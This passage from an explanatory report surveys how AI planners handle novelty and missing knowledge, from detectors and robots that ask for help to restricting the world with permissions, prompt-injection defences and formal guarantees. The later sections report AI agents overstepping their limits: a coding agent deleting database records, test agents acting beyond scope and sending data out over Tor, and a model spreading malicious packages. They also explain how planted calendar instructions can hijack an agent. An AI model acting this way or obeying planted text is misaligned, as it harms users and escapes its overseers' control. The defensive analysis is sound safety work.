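Even a detector far better than those in Li and colleagues' tests would raise mostly false alarms when novel events are rare. Suppose one step in 10,000 is novel, and the detector catches 95% of novel events and wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary steps. In a million steps, it would catch 95 of the 100 novel events and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary steps.

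*P(novel | alarm) = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%*

More than 99% of the alarms are false. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. In Li and colleagues' tests, 40% of outliers were caught and 5% of familiar inputs were flagged. At those rates, only about one alarm in 1,250 would be right.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does when an alarm sounds. There are about 106 alarms for each novel event the detector catches, so stopping at every alarm is worthwhile if an unnoticed event is more than 106 times as harmful as a stop. A delivery robot can pause for two seconds with very little harm. Braking hard on a busy road is dangerous, and Uber suppressed its test car's braking for a second because of false alarms.

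Repeated evidence helps a great deal. If an alarm sounds on three steps in a row, and the errors on each step are independent, the chance that something novel is going on rises from 0.94% after the first alarm to 47% after the second and nearly 99% after the third. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a harmless shadow that triggers a false alarm once will probably do so again on the next step. The novelty also has to last for three steps to set off all three alarms.

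### Changing Monopoly in the middle of a tournament

Agents in the SAIL-ON programme faced lasting novelty, and the programme counted any violation of an agent's assumptions as novel. DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, asked for software that generates novel situations and for agents that identify and respond to them. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains that some groups built the novelty generators and others built the agents.

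One of the test domains was Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a trial as 100 games against three standard opponents. During one of the games, the evaluators changed something and kept the change for the rest of the trial. An independent evaluator, which DARPA funded separately, scored the agents on nine kinds of change. The paper's own agent did as follows on four of them:

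| | Detection accuracy | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 76% |
| The change it detected best | 90% | 70% |
| The change that hurt it most | 48% | 29% |
| The change that helped it most | 90% | 94% |
| A change it seldom detected | 32% | 82% |

Over all nine, its detection accuracy averaged 56%, against 32% for the best competitor on each. Its win rate averaged 70% after a change, compared with 76% without one. Its lowest win rate after a change was 29%, barely above the 25% expected for each of four equal players, and the best competitor won 43% in that case.

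Detection and success were only weakly related. The agent won more games than usual under a change that it mostly failed to detect, presumably because its strategy still worked. So a system needs to detect only the novelties that make its plan bad, and a detector that measures strangeness can't distinguish those from the rest. These results are from 2021 and cover one team and one board game. The agent could gather evidence over dozens of games, but the painter's ladder may be there for only one afternoon.

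SAIL-ON's measures separate detecting a change from coping with it. According to *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), they include the percentage of trials in which the agent correctly detects the novelty, how many instances it needs on average to do so, and how well it performs once the novelty is present. For a simulated military mission, the paper gives an agent 1 point if it detects the novelty, characterises it and succeeds, and half a point if it detects the novelty but understands only enough to abort. This scoring rewards caution more than the agent benchmarks that give no credit for an honest report of missing information.

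### Novelty from the tester's own list

To compare results across games, robots and image recognition, researchers needed a definition of novelty that didn't depend on the task. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), Pat Langley proposed a framework in 2020 for describing environments with goal-directed physical agents and how those environments can change. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) aims to cover everything from symbolic AI to reinforcement learning and image recognition. It uses separate measures of dissimilarity for the world and for what the agent observes.

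The separation is useful because something can be new in the world without being new in the robot's observations, such as a ladder behind a closed door. A smear on the camera lens makes the observations new even though the corridor hasn't changed. But someone has to choose what the measure compares. If it compares only the positions of parcels and the state of doors, adding a ladder to the corridor doesn't change its measured similarity to yesterday's corridor.

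A related limit is that the tests cover only novelties that people have already thought of. SAIL-ON's working group sorted novelties into eight levels, which *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, lists as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. This list is broader than most designers would write, and it guards against testing only new objects. But a program that injects a new rule into Monopoly has to represent that rule, so the tester's model already includes the change that the agent's model lacks.

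Keeping the list of changes secret from the teams makes the comparison between agents fair, and an agent that handles many hidden changes is probably more robust than one that handles few. But the results can't show how often agents would detect changes the testers never imagined, because the list contains none.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot that can't identify what is wrong may still be able to ask someone. The difficulty is asking when it matters without asking all the time. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that controls this trade-off. For example, a person might tell a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two, one plastic and one metal.

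1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds a fifth, E, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each letter a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and if the right answer is E, the person supplies the missing step.

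The cut-off comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that works even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. The designer collects N example scenarios with known right answers and gives each a score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. For a tolerated failure rate ε, let q be the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score. The program keeps the options with a probability of at least 1 − q, and then:

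*P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε*

With 99 examples and ε = 15%, q is the 85th smallest score. If a new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 85 is at least 85%. Suppose q is 0.7, so the cut-off is 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 50% and the metal one 35%, both stay and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 80%, only that option stays and the robot goes ahead.

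In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, Ren and colleagues aimed for an acceptable plan 85% of the time. The robot chose one 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. Without help, it chose an acceptable plan 62% of the time. When they replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, a poorer model that was biased towards answering D or E, the robot still chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases.

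The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because a robot can choose the right plan and still fail to carry it out, for example by dropping a bowl. The proof also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the surroundings correctly, the robot can carry out its chosen step, and people answer faithfully.

Above all, KnowNo's guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples. It therefore covers only the kinds of ambiguity the designer has sampled. If the model is confidently wrong about some other kind, only one option survives the cut-off and the robot acts without asking. Option E helps only if the model gives it enough probability. The guarantee is also an average, so if one scenario in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, a robot could fail in every dangerous scenario and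 still meet a success target of 85% or even 99%.

Current language-model agents have far more knowledge than KnowNo's planner, but their 2026 results on AgentAbstain and HiL-Bench don't suggest that they reliably know when to ask. Most of the gaps in HiL-Bench appeared only during the work, which would make them hard for KnowNo too, since it starts from a set of known options. Training improved the agents' questions, so asking looks more like a skill they are still learning than a fixed limit.

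Half of AgentAbstain's tasks are also flawed, a higher share than in an office. If one request in 100 needed a question, an agent that asked in 60% of those cases and in 5% of the others would ask about eight needless questions for each useful one. Its users might tolerate that if the questions were short, but they might also start approving whatever the agent proposed without reading it.

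## Can an agent track what it does not know and extend its model?

An agent that asks a person about every gap in its knowledge can only work when someone is available to answer. To work more independently, it has to track which parts of its knowledge are complete, search for what the other parts lack, and add what it finds to its model.

### One complete directory

The Internet Softbot, which researchers at the University of Washington built in the early 1990s, carried out users' requests by typing commands into a Unix computer. Under the closed world assumption, it would conclude that any file it had not yet seen did not exist. Under the open world assumption, it could never tell that it had finished a job such as "print all the files in /papers", because there might always be another file.

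Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, describe XII, a planner that let the Softbot close its world one piece at a time. The command "ls -a" lists every file in a directory. After running it on the directory /tex and seeing two files, the Softbot knows that /tex contains no others. It can't store this as separate facts, because there are infinitely many names that no file in /tex has. It stores one statement instead:

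*LCW(f is in /tex)*

LCW stands for "local closed world". In general, LCW(Φ) means that every true instance of Φ is in the Softbot's database of facts. The Softbot keeps these statements in a second database and uses both to answer a question:

1. If the fact is in the first database, it gives the recorded answer.
2. If the fact is missing, but the second database implies that the Softbot has complete information on the matter, it answers "false".
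3. Otherwise, it answers "unknown".

After the listing, "notes.tex is in /tex" is therefore false, while "notes.tex is in /papers" is still unknown.

The Softbot's own actions can create or destroy complete information, such as knowledge of the names and lengths of all the files in /tex, so it updates the second database as it works. *Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates* (Golden, Weld and Etzioni, 1994) presents a method for making these updates.

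| Action | What happens to its complete information |
|---|---|
| Compress a file in /tex | It no longer has complete information on lengths, because this file's length has changed. |
| Move a file into /tex | It still knows every name, but it loses complete information on lengths unless it knows the new file's length. |
| Move a file out of /tex | It loses nothing, because it still knows the lengths of the files that remain. |
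| Delete every file in /tex | It has complete information on the contents, whatever it knew before. |

XII accounts for these losses when it plans. If a later step needs the length of every file in a directory, and an earlier step moves in a file whose length is unknown, XII can add a step that measures the new file.

The Softbot can also use complete information to decide when to stop looking. Suppose a user wants an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80, and the airline has none. If the Softbot knows that the airline lists all its own flights, it doesn't need to try every travel agent as well. Golden and colleagues measured the benefit on two sets of file-handling problems.

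| Problems | Plans examined | Steps executed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 of them solvable, with LCW | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| The same problems without LCW | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 problems, all solvable, with LCW | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| The same problems without LCW | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

The saving was much larger in the set that included impossible tasks, because without LCW the Softbot kept searching for files that weren't there. The figures without LCW are too low because the Softbot hit a 100-second limit on eight problems in the first set and one in the second. With LCW, it finished them all.

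The bookkeeping took little computing time, about 2 milliseconds for an inference and 1.2 for an update, according to *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, 1997). The method missed some valid conclusions, but it found over 99% of the ones the researchers wanted. Later methods find every valid conclusion for certain kinds of knowledge. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas) gives one that is still fast, and *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2006) gives one that works even if the set of objects is unknown or infinite.

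XII assumes that nothing changes without its knowledge. If a colleague saves notes.tex in /tex after the listing, the planner will wrongly conclude that the file doesn't exist. The Softbot partly dealt with this by giving its beliefs expiry times. It also relied on its designers to describe correctly what each command reports. Plain "ls", for instance, leaves out files whose names begin with a dot, so describing its output as complete would have led the Softbot to false conclusions. The language models that Min and colleagues tested had no such descriptions, and often misjudged whether a source was complete.

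### How many parcels are there?

The Softbot learns about new files by listing them, but sometimes an agent has to infer from indirect evidence that an object exists, without knowing how many objects there are. *Open-universe* probability models are designed for this. In 2005, Brian Milch, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced BLOG (Bayesian Logic), a language for writing such models.

For the office robot's two records, "parcel 17" and "the parcel for Okafor", a BLOG model could replace the unique names assumption with three statements:

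- There are one, two or three parcels, with equal probability.
- Each parcel is equally likely to be brown or white.
- Each record describes one of the parcels, picked at random.

The first is a *number statement*, which an ordinary Bayesian model with a fixed list of objects doesn't have. If there are n parcels, the two records describe the same one with probability 1/n. Suppose both records also give the parcel's colour, and neither makes mistakes. The probability that both say "brown" is:

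*P(both brown | n) = (1/n) × ½ + (1 − 1/n) × ¼*

This is 1/2 for one parcel, 3/8 for two and 1/3 for three. Bayes' rule then gives the middle column below, and a similar calculation gives the last one.

| | Before reading the colours | Both records say brown | One says brown, the other white |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parcel | 33% | 41% | 0 |
| Two parcels | 33% | 31% | 43% |
| Three parcels | 33% | 28% | 57% |
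| Both records describe the same parcel | 61% | 76% | 0 |

If the colours match, the robot should probably make one trip. If they differ, it can infer that there is a second parcel, although nobody gave it a list of two parcels. It also assigns a high probability to a third parcel, though no record may ever mention it. A designer who doesn't want to cap the number of parcels at three can use a distribution with no upper limit.

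Russell and colleagues also applied open-universe models to monitoring the nuclear test ban, where a program has to infer the number of earthquakes and explosions from vibrations at many stations. A program with an open-universe model of the solar system could similarly have proposed Neptune to explain the motion of Uranus.

Such a model drops domain closure only for the kinds of object it includes. The robot can infer a fourth or a fortieth parcel if the number statement allows it, but it can't infer a ladder, because the model has no statement about ladders.

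### Making room for a third possibility

When an agent adds a new possibility to its model, it must decide how likely that possibility is. Bayes' rule can't help, since it only redistributes probability among hypotheses the agent already has. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this case, which they called *reverse Bayesianism*.

Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.6 to the parcel being at reception and 0.4 to its being in the mail room. It then learns that the building has a storage locker, which it had no term for. Under the rule, the two old possibilities give up probability in proportion:

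*new probability of an old state = (1 − δ) × its old probability*

The new state gets probability δ. If δ is 0.10, the robot's probabilities become 0.54 for reception, 0.36 for the mail room and 0.10 for the locker. Reception is still one and a half times as likely as the mail room. The name comes from the update the robot makes if it later finds the locker empty. Bayes' rule then divides the other two probabilities by 0.9, which gives back 0.6 and 0.4.

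The rule doesn't determine the value of 0.10 for δ, since 0.01 or 0.5 would preserve the ratio just as well. Karni and Vierø derive probabilities from a person's choices, so in their theory δ is inferred from the bets the person makes after the discovery. Their theory describes a person who already has an opinion about the locker, but a robot's designer has to choose a value for δ.

In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating from past observations how likely the next one is to be something new. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If the robot has traced 200 parcels, and found 20 of them in places where it found no other parcel, the chance that the next will be somewhere new is about 20/200, or 10%. This estimate covers all the undiscovered places together, so only part of the 10% should go to the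 locker. It also assumes that future parcels will go missing in much the same way as past ones.

Keeping the old ratio isn't always right either. Suppose the robot learns about the locker from a guard, who explains that he moves one in six of the parcels left at reception to the locker. The sensible probabilities are now 0.50 for reception, 0.40 for the mail room and 0.10 for the locker, because the whole 10% came from reception. A defender of the rule can reply that the guard gave the robot both a new possibility and some evidence, and that the robot should apply the rule to the possibility and Bayes' rule to the evidence. This is reasonable, but then the rule is safe only for a discovery that carries no information about the old possibilities.

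The theory also covers only what happens after the robot finds out that the locker exists. The missing actions that Halpern and colleagues studied likewise had to be discovered first. Language models have changed discovery more than any other part of the problem, because they can suggest thousands of places where a parcel might be.

### Guesses that a robot has to check

HUME, the household planner by Xiao and colleagues, starts with a map of the furniture and a PDDL description of the robot's skills. Its language model proposes hypotheses about what is missing. Each hypothesis includes the change it would make to the PDDL description and the situation in which the robot could check it. To check "there is a plate in the fridge", for example, the robot must be at the fridge with the door open. "The plate is orange" makes sense only if the plate exists, and the robot must be holding the plate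 to check it.

The planner then treats checks as actions. It plans as though every check will succeed, an approach taken from FF-Replan. Handling an object with an unchecked hypothesis carries a penalty of 10, compared with 1 for an ordinary action, which favors plans that check first. If a check fails, the language model receives a record of the failure and proposes something else.

In one task, the robot had to turn off the living room light from a panel with two switches. It guessed that the first switch controlled the light, pressed it, drove to the living room and saw that the light was still on, so it went back and pressed the second. In another, a robot had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds and guessed that each press of the "+" button would add 10. When the display showed an increase of 5, it corrected its model and reached 40. With its original guess, it would have pressed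 the button four times from zero and defrosted the food for only 20 seconds.

Xiao and colleagues compared three ways of handling missing knowledge, each with a classical planner and with GPT-4.1 as the planner. The first added nothing to the model, the second added the language model's guesses as facts, and the third used HUME's method to check the guesses. They tested these in a version of the blocks world with machines whose effects the robot had to discover, in simulated houses, and on a real robot. Planners that added nothing consistently failed in the blocks world because the initial model lacked what the tasks required. With both kinds of planner, checking the guesses worked better than trusting them. For example, a robot that trusted its guesses would heat the first burger it found, whether or not it was chicken. The real-robot test was small, with five tasks and three trials of each,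 and the researchers repeated failed movements until they worked, so it measured planning more than the robot's ability to carry out the plans.

HUME records each hypothesis only as true, false or unknown, so it doesn't need a number like the 0.10 above. Xiao and colleagues chose this because language models don't yet give reliable probabilities for their own guesses. Without probabilities, though, the planner can't weigh risks. It treats a guess that is almost certainly wrong the same as one that is almost certainly right, even if acting on the wrong one would break something.

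### Remembering where the parcel isn't

A language model can also have a much smaller role. *MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses one only to translate the text of a simulated world into facts and the planner's actions into commands. The program itself generates the guesses from what the agent has seen and where it has been.

If a recipe requires grilling and the agent hasn't found a grill, MemPlan adds a placeholder called "unknown_grill_1" to the planning problem. The planner can then make a complete plan that uses the placeholder. In one run, no available command matched the grilling step, so the agent looked around, found a barbecue, and replaced the placeholder with it.

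For each object it hasn't found, the program scores possible locations from 0 to 1 by how relevant they seem to the goal. With the settings used in the experiments, checking a location costs 1 if its score is at least 0.5, and more if the score is lower. A score of 0.2 gives a cost of 1 + 10 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 4. After the agent searches a location without success, the program excludes that location from later plans.

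The main test used 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation.

| Method | Tasks completed | Average steps | Language-model tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemPlan | 100% | 6.9 | 0.91 million |
| ReAct with GPT-5.1, where the language model chooses each action | 98.5% | 10.9 | 2.74 million |
| LLM-DP, which plans from a language model's guesses about the missing facts | 96% | 13.2 | 0.63 million |
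| PDDLEGO+, where the language model rewrites the planning problem (better of two versions) | 94.8% | 14.3 | 2.31 million |

MemPlan's advantage here is mostly efficiency, since the others also complete nearly all the tasks. Part of that advantage comes from having a description of actions and their effects. When Song and Hoehndorf gave GPT-4o the same kind of description, its success rate rose from 21% to 86%. On a harder cooking benchmark where some actions have delayed effects, MemPlan completed 41% of tasks and ReAct with GPT-5.1 completed 25%.

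Removing parts of the system showed which ones mattered, although only on seven text games with three runs of each. Without placeholders, the average score fell from 1.00 to 0.27, because the planner couldn't plan with an object it hadn't seen. Without the record of failed searches, the score fell to 0.64, and the agent repeated 12 checks per run. Giving every location the same cost left the score at 1.00 but increased the average number of steps from 31 to 38.

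Each record of a failed search, such as "I searched the mail room and the parcel isn't there", is a local closed world statement, because the agent treats that one search as complete. Unlike the Softbot's beliefs, these records have no expiry time. Song and Hoehndorf warn that the agent may wrongly rule out a location if it misreads the result of a search. In a real office, the agent would also never look in the mail room again, even if a colleague later put the parcel there.

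### When the goal uses a different word

A formulation can also fail because its vocabulary doesn't match the user's. If a user asks for a "heated" potato but the available actions can only make things "hot", a classical planner finds no action that achieves the goal and reports that no plan exists. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to match such words before planning starts.

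The language model in EvoPlan also writes the plans. A separate program called VAL checks each plan against the PDDL description and reports the first action whose preconditions don't hold. The language model revises the plan, and the system keeps the versions that get furthest before an error. If a plan needs an object that the robot hasn't found, the robot explores, and the system adds what the robot sees to the problem.

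EvoPlan succeeded on 98.5% of 134 ALFWorld tasks, whether or not the goal used the planner's own words. Fast Downward, the classical planner that HUME and MemPlan use, solved only the 59 tasks (44% of the total) whose goal words it had. But it didn't get the translated goals, and it solved every household task in tests where the words agreed and the starting state was known. The comparison is therefore good evidence for translating the goal, but little evidence for having a language model write the plan. In a test with misleading names, a simpler loop that repaired one plan at a time solved 88% of problems, against 82% and 74% for two versions of EvoPlan's search, though its plans were longer.

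EvoPlan tries to extend the list of what counts as success. From recordings of people driving robots along pavements, it learns limits that no user would think to state, such as staying at least 0.48 metres from the nearest obstacle. The recordings contain only acceptable behaviour, so the researchers exaggerated them to create bad examples. In 1,839 simulated trips, a check based on these limits reduced the share that ended in a collision from 38.1% to 18.5% for one navigation program, and from 30.1% to 5.2% for another. Success rates barely changed. The limits improve behaviour that the goal doesn't mention, but they cover only the quantities that the researchers chose to measure. When the researchers left out every bad example about crowding, the learned limits kept only 4% of the ability to detect crowding that those examples had provided.

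### What the planners can't add

Each of the three systems can add some things to its model and has to take others as given.

| System | What it can add | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| HUME | Objects, their properties, and effects of known actions | The robot's skills; the words for missing things, which must come from the user's instruction; a goal that logic can express |
| MemPlan | Objects it needs, and where they might be | Types of object, relations, and all actions with their preconditions and effects |
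| EvoPlan | Objects it finds, matches between goal words and its own, and limits on movement | The action descriptions, and the measurements from which it learns the limits |

The checks have limits too. VAL can confirm that a plan follows from the PDDL description, but not that the description matches the building. HUME checks its guesses against the world using a model that interprets camera images, but that model can be wrong. In one failed run, it mistook a fish burger for a chicken one. HUME also accepts a hypothesis without checking it if the language model gives no way to test it.

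As described, none of the three would plan around the painter's ladder. HUME looks for what the instruction mentions, and "take the parcel to room 214" doesn't mention a ladder. It also assumes its skills work reliably, so a robot that can't get through the corridor has no hypothesis to revise. Xiao and colleagues suggest using failures as a second source of new concepts. A current language model could easily name the ladder in a camera image and propose that it blocks the corridor. The robot could then plan another route, or wait. To move the ladder, it would need a skill its designers had not given it.

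## Can the world be restricted to fit the model?

An easier way to deal with the painter's ladder is to keep painters out of the corridor while the robot is working. The robot's model then doesn't need a term for ladders, because the building's managers have changed the building to match the model. Factory engineers did this long before researchers built planners that could extend their own models.

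### Fences, service areas and permissions

An industrial robot often works in a fenced cell. Clamps hold each part in the same position, so the robot can weld without working out where the part is. If anyone opens the gate, a switch stops the robot, so its program has no need of a term for people. A clamp can still crack, but the fence prevents many kinds of events that the program doesn't model.

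A driverless car's operational design domain is a weaker restriction, because other road users inside it can still do as they like. For example, keeping Waymo's driverless cars off freeways doesn't keep them away from closed lanes on city streets.

A narrow set of permissions is the equivalent of a fence for software agents. If the coding agent at PocketOS had held a credential that could only read the database, it could not have deleted the records, whatever it misunderstood. A permission limit works even if nobody has foreseen why an agent might do something harmful, but someone has to know what each credential allows.

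When an agent is given a list of permitted targets, anything not on the list is off limits, which is the strict closed world assumption applied to permission. A list of forbidden targets leaves everything else open, and models in UK AISI's tests occasionally used that as an excuse for their actions.

### What a planted instruction can do

Permissions don't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a calendar entry telling it to forward the user's files. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees against such attacks. They propose more limited agents, designed so that untrusted text can't trigger any action with harmful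 side effects. Here are three of their six designs, with what each one gives up.

| Design | What planted text can still do | What the agent can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's own request | Use what it finds |
| The model fixes its steps before reading anything untrusted | Change the contents of a step, such as the text of an email | Change its plan because of what it reads |
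| A separate model without tools reads each document and answers yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | Follow a clue from one document to another |

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), allows more complicated tasks:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, a second model without tools reads the text and returns a value, such as an email address.
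3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may see it, and checks these labels against a security policy before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the visitor list to the person named in the meeting notes, and an attacker has put their own address in the notes. The attacker can't add a step to the program, but they can change the recipient. The labels show that only staff may see the list and that the address came from the notes, so the interpreter can block the email or ask the user.

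Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. *LACUNA* (2026), a paper on safe agent programs, describes AgentDojo as an environment that plants injections in an agent's tool outputs. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended agent completed 84%. The restricted agent therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks than the undefended one.

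The restriction could rule out many more tasks in an office. CaMeL has to write its program before it reads any untrusted text, so it can't do a task whose steps are in that text, such as "do what the landlord's email asks" or "work through the to-do list on this page". People often ask assistants to do such things. The guarantee also covers only the agent's actions, not the truth of what it writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that text planted in a calendar can still alter the schedule that an agent of this kind sends to the user's boss.

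### Closing the test environments

After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI restricted their tests in similar ways. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and asked outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to adopt new practices:

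- Run the test without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the test environment beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.
- Confirm that the task can be solved.
- State which targets and actions are in scope.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if the model leaves its scope.

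Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). Such a claim turned out to be false in the July incidents. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured.

Live monitoring would have helped in the UK incident. The agents' unsanctioned actions began on July 25, but UK AISI's security team noticed them only on July 28, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. The team stopped every run within about an hour. UK AISI is now adding monitors that can block an action as it happens. It is also checking that tasks can be solved as intended, because errors in some prompts had misled agents into thinking they had to go beyond the task's scope.

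The Institute will not cut off the internet altogether, because real attackers have access to it and a test without it may underestimate what a model could help them do. Instead, it will require a justification for each grant of access and use finer network controls. These can be hard to design. For example, an agent may need to download tools from PyPI, but Mythos 5 used the same registry to distribute malicious software, so a filter would have to allow downloads and block uploads.

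Stating the scope also changes what a test measures. If the prompt forbids attacks on outsiders, the test can still show how good a model is at hacking, but it no longer shows whether the model would leave outsiders alone without being told. Testers can study that separately in a simulation, but the model may recognise the simulation and behave better than it otherwise would.

### A guarantee about a model

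Tests can't cover every situation, however well testers contain them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore propose that the most dangerous AI systems should come with mathematical guarantees. Their approach has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
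- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose the office robot travels at 1 metre per second and takes one second and half a metre to stop. The world model assumes that people can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second and that the robot's sensors detect everyone nearby. The specification is that the robot never touches anyone while it is moving. If the robot brakes whenever a person comes within 2.5 metres, a verifier can prove that it meets the specification. While the robot is stopping, the person can cover at most 2 metres and the robot half a metre, so the robot has stopped by the time they could meet.

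The robot's proof covers every path a walker could take, so the model doesn't have to predict where anyone will walk. Uber's test car, by contrast, predicted a single path for Elaine Herzberg, usually the wrong one. A model like the robot's is called a *sound over-approximation* because it includes everything that can really happen and probably much that can't. But the proof doesn't cover someone on a scooter, or someone who steps out of a doorway that the sensors can't see into.

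Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all potential future effects relevant to the specification. This requirement is the closed world assumption in the broad sense, stated explicitly as a condition of the guarantee.

Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. Rowhammer is an attack of this kind. A proof about a program normally assumes that a bit in memory changes only when an instruction writes to it, which is the STRIPS assumption applied to a memory chip. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of memory so rapidly that it disturbs the electric charge in neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. The attacker can then alter data that, according to the proof, the program cannot change. The proof may be valid, but its model doesn't include the possibility that accessing one row changes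 another.

As one remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues discuss extending the proofs to the hardware, with sensors and chips that detect tampering. This would bring attacks like Rowhammer into the model, but the larger proof would have assumptions of its own.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

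He thinks the threats that matter most are too complicated to model. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect a person, a program would have to simulate years in the life of a human body, with some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. The program would also need accurate data about the body at the start, and a map of a millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

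Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a safety guarantee doesn't need exact predictions. To show that a virus can't infect people, she argues, a program could check whether any of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. She accepts that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. The test is far more practical than simulating a body, but it is also narrower. Dickson points out that someone could insert harmful DNA directly into a cell, and a virus that destroyed crops would pass the test too.

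Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests in a comment on Ammann's post that a DNA synthesis machine should make only sequences that a safety board has approved. A verifier would then have to prove only that the machine makes no other sequences, which requires no model of the human body. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and researchers would have to wait for approval before making a new one.

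In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro adds that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. A critic replies that this works for a program's own behaviour but not for its effects on everything else. To prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server, the verifier would need a description of that server and every other system the program might reach. The objection is strong for an agent on the open internet, but much weaker for a controller that can only open and close a valve.

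Ammann also rejects the choice between certainty and mere estimates, since a proof can put an upper limit on a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues explain how to allow for errors in the world model. If a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then:

*P(the specification holds in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ*

If ε is one in 100,000, this is 99% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 100,000. Guarantees are therefore much easier to give for short periods, after which the system has to pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Finding a value for ε is difficult. By the same calculation as for Waymo's mileage, engineers relying on experience alone would need about 300,000 steps without an error to support a figure of one in 100,000, and the figure would hold only if future conditions resembled past ones.

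A monitor can also check whether events stay within what the world model allows, and hand control to a simpler backup system if they don't. The office robot could stop whenever its sensors measured someone moving faster than 2 metres per second. Checking a stated assumption like this is easier than detecting novelty in general, but the monitor can miss events its sensors don't register. The backup also has to be safe, and switching off is not safe for a car in traffic.

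Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, wrote under Ammann's post that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This criticism is unfair when the guarantee openly depends on assumptions, because the monitor checks whether they hold. His stronger objection is that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. Ammann says the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots, for which it is a poor fit because natural language is too open.

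### A £59 million test

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to make this work. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

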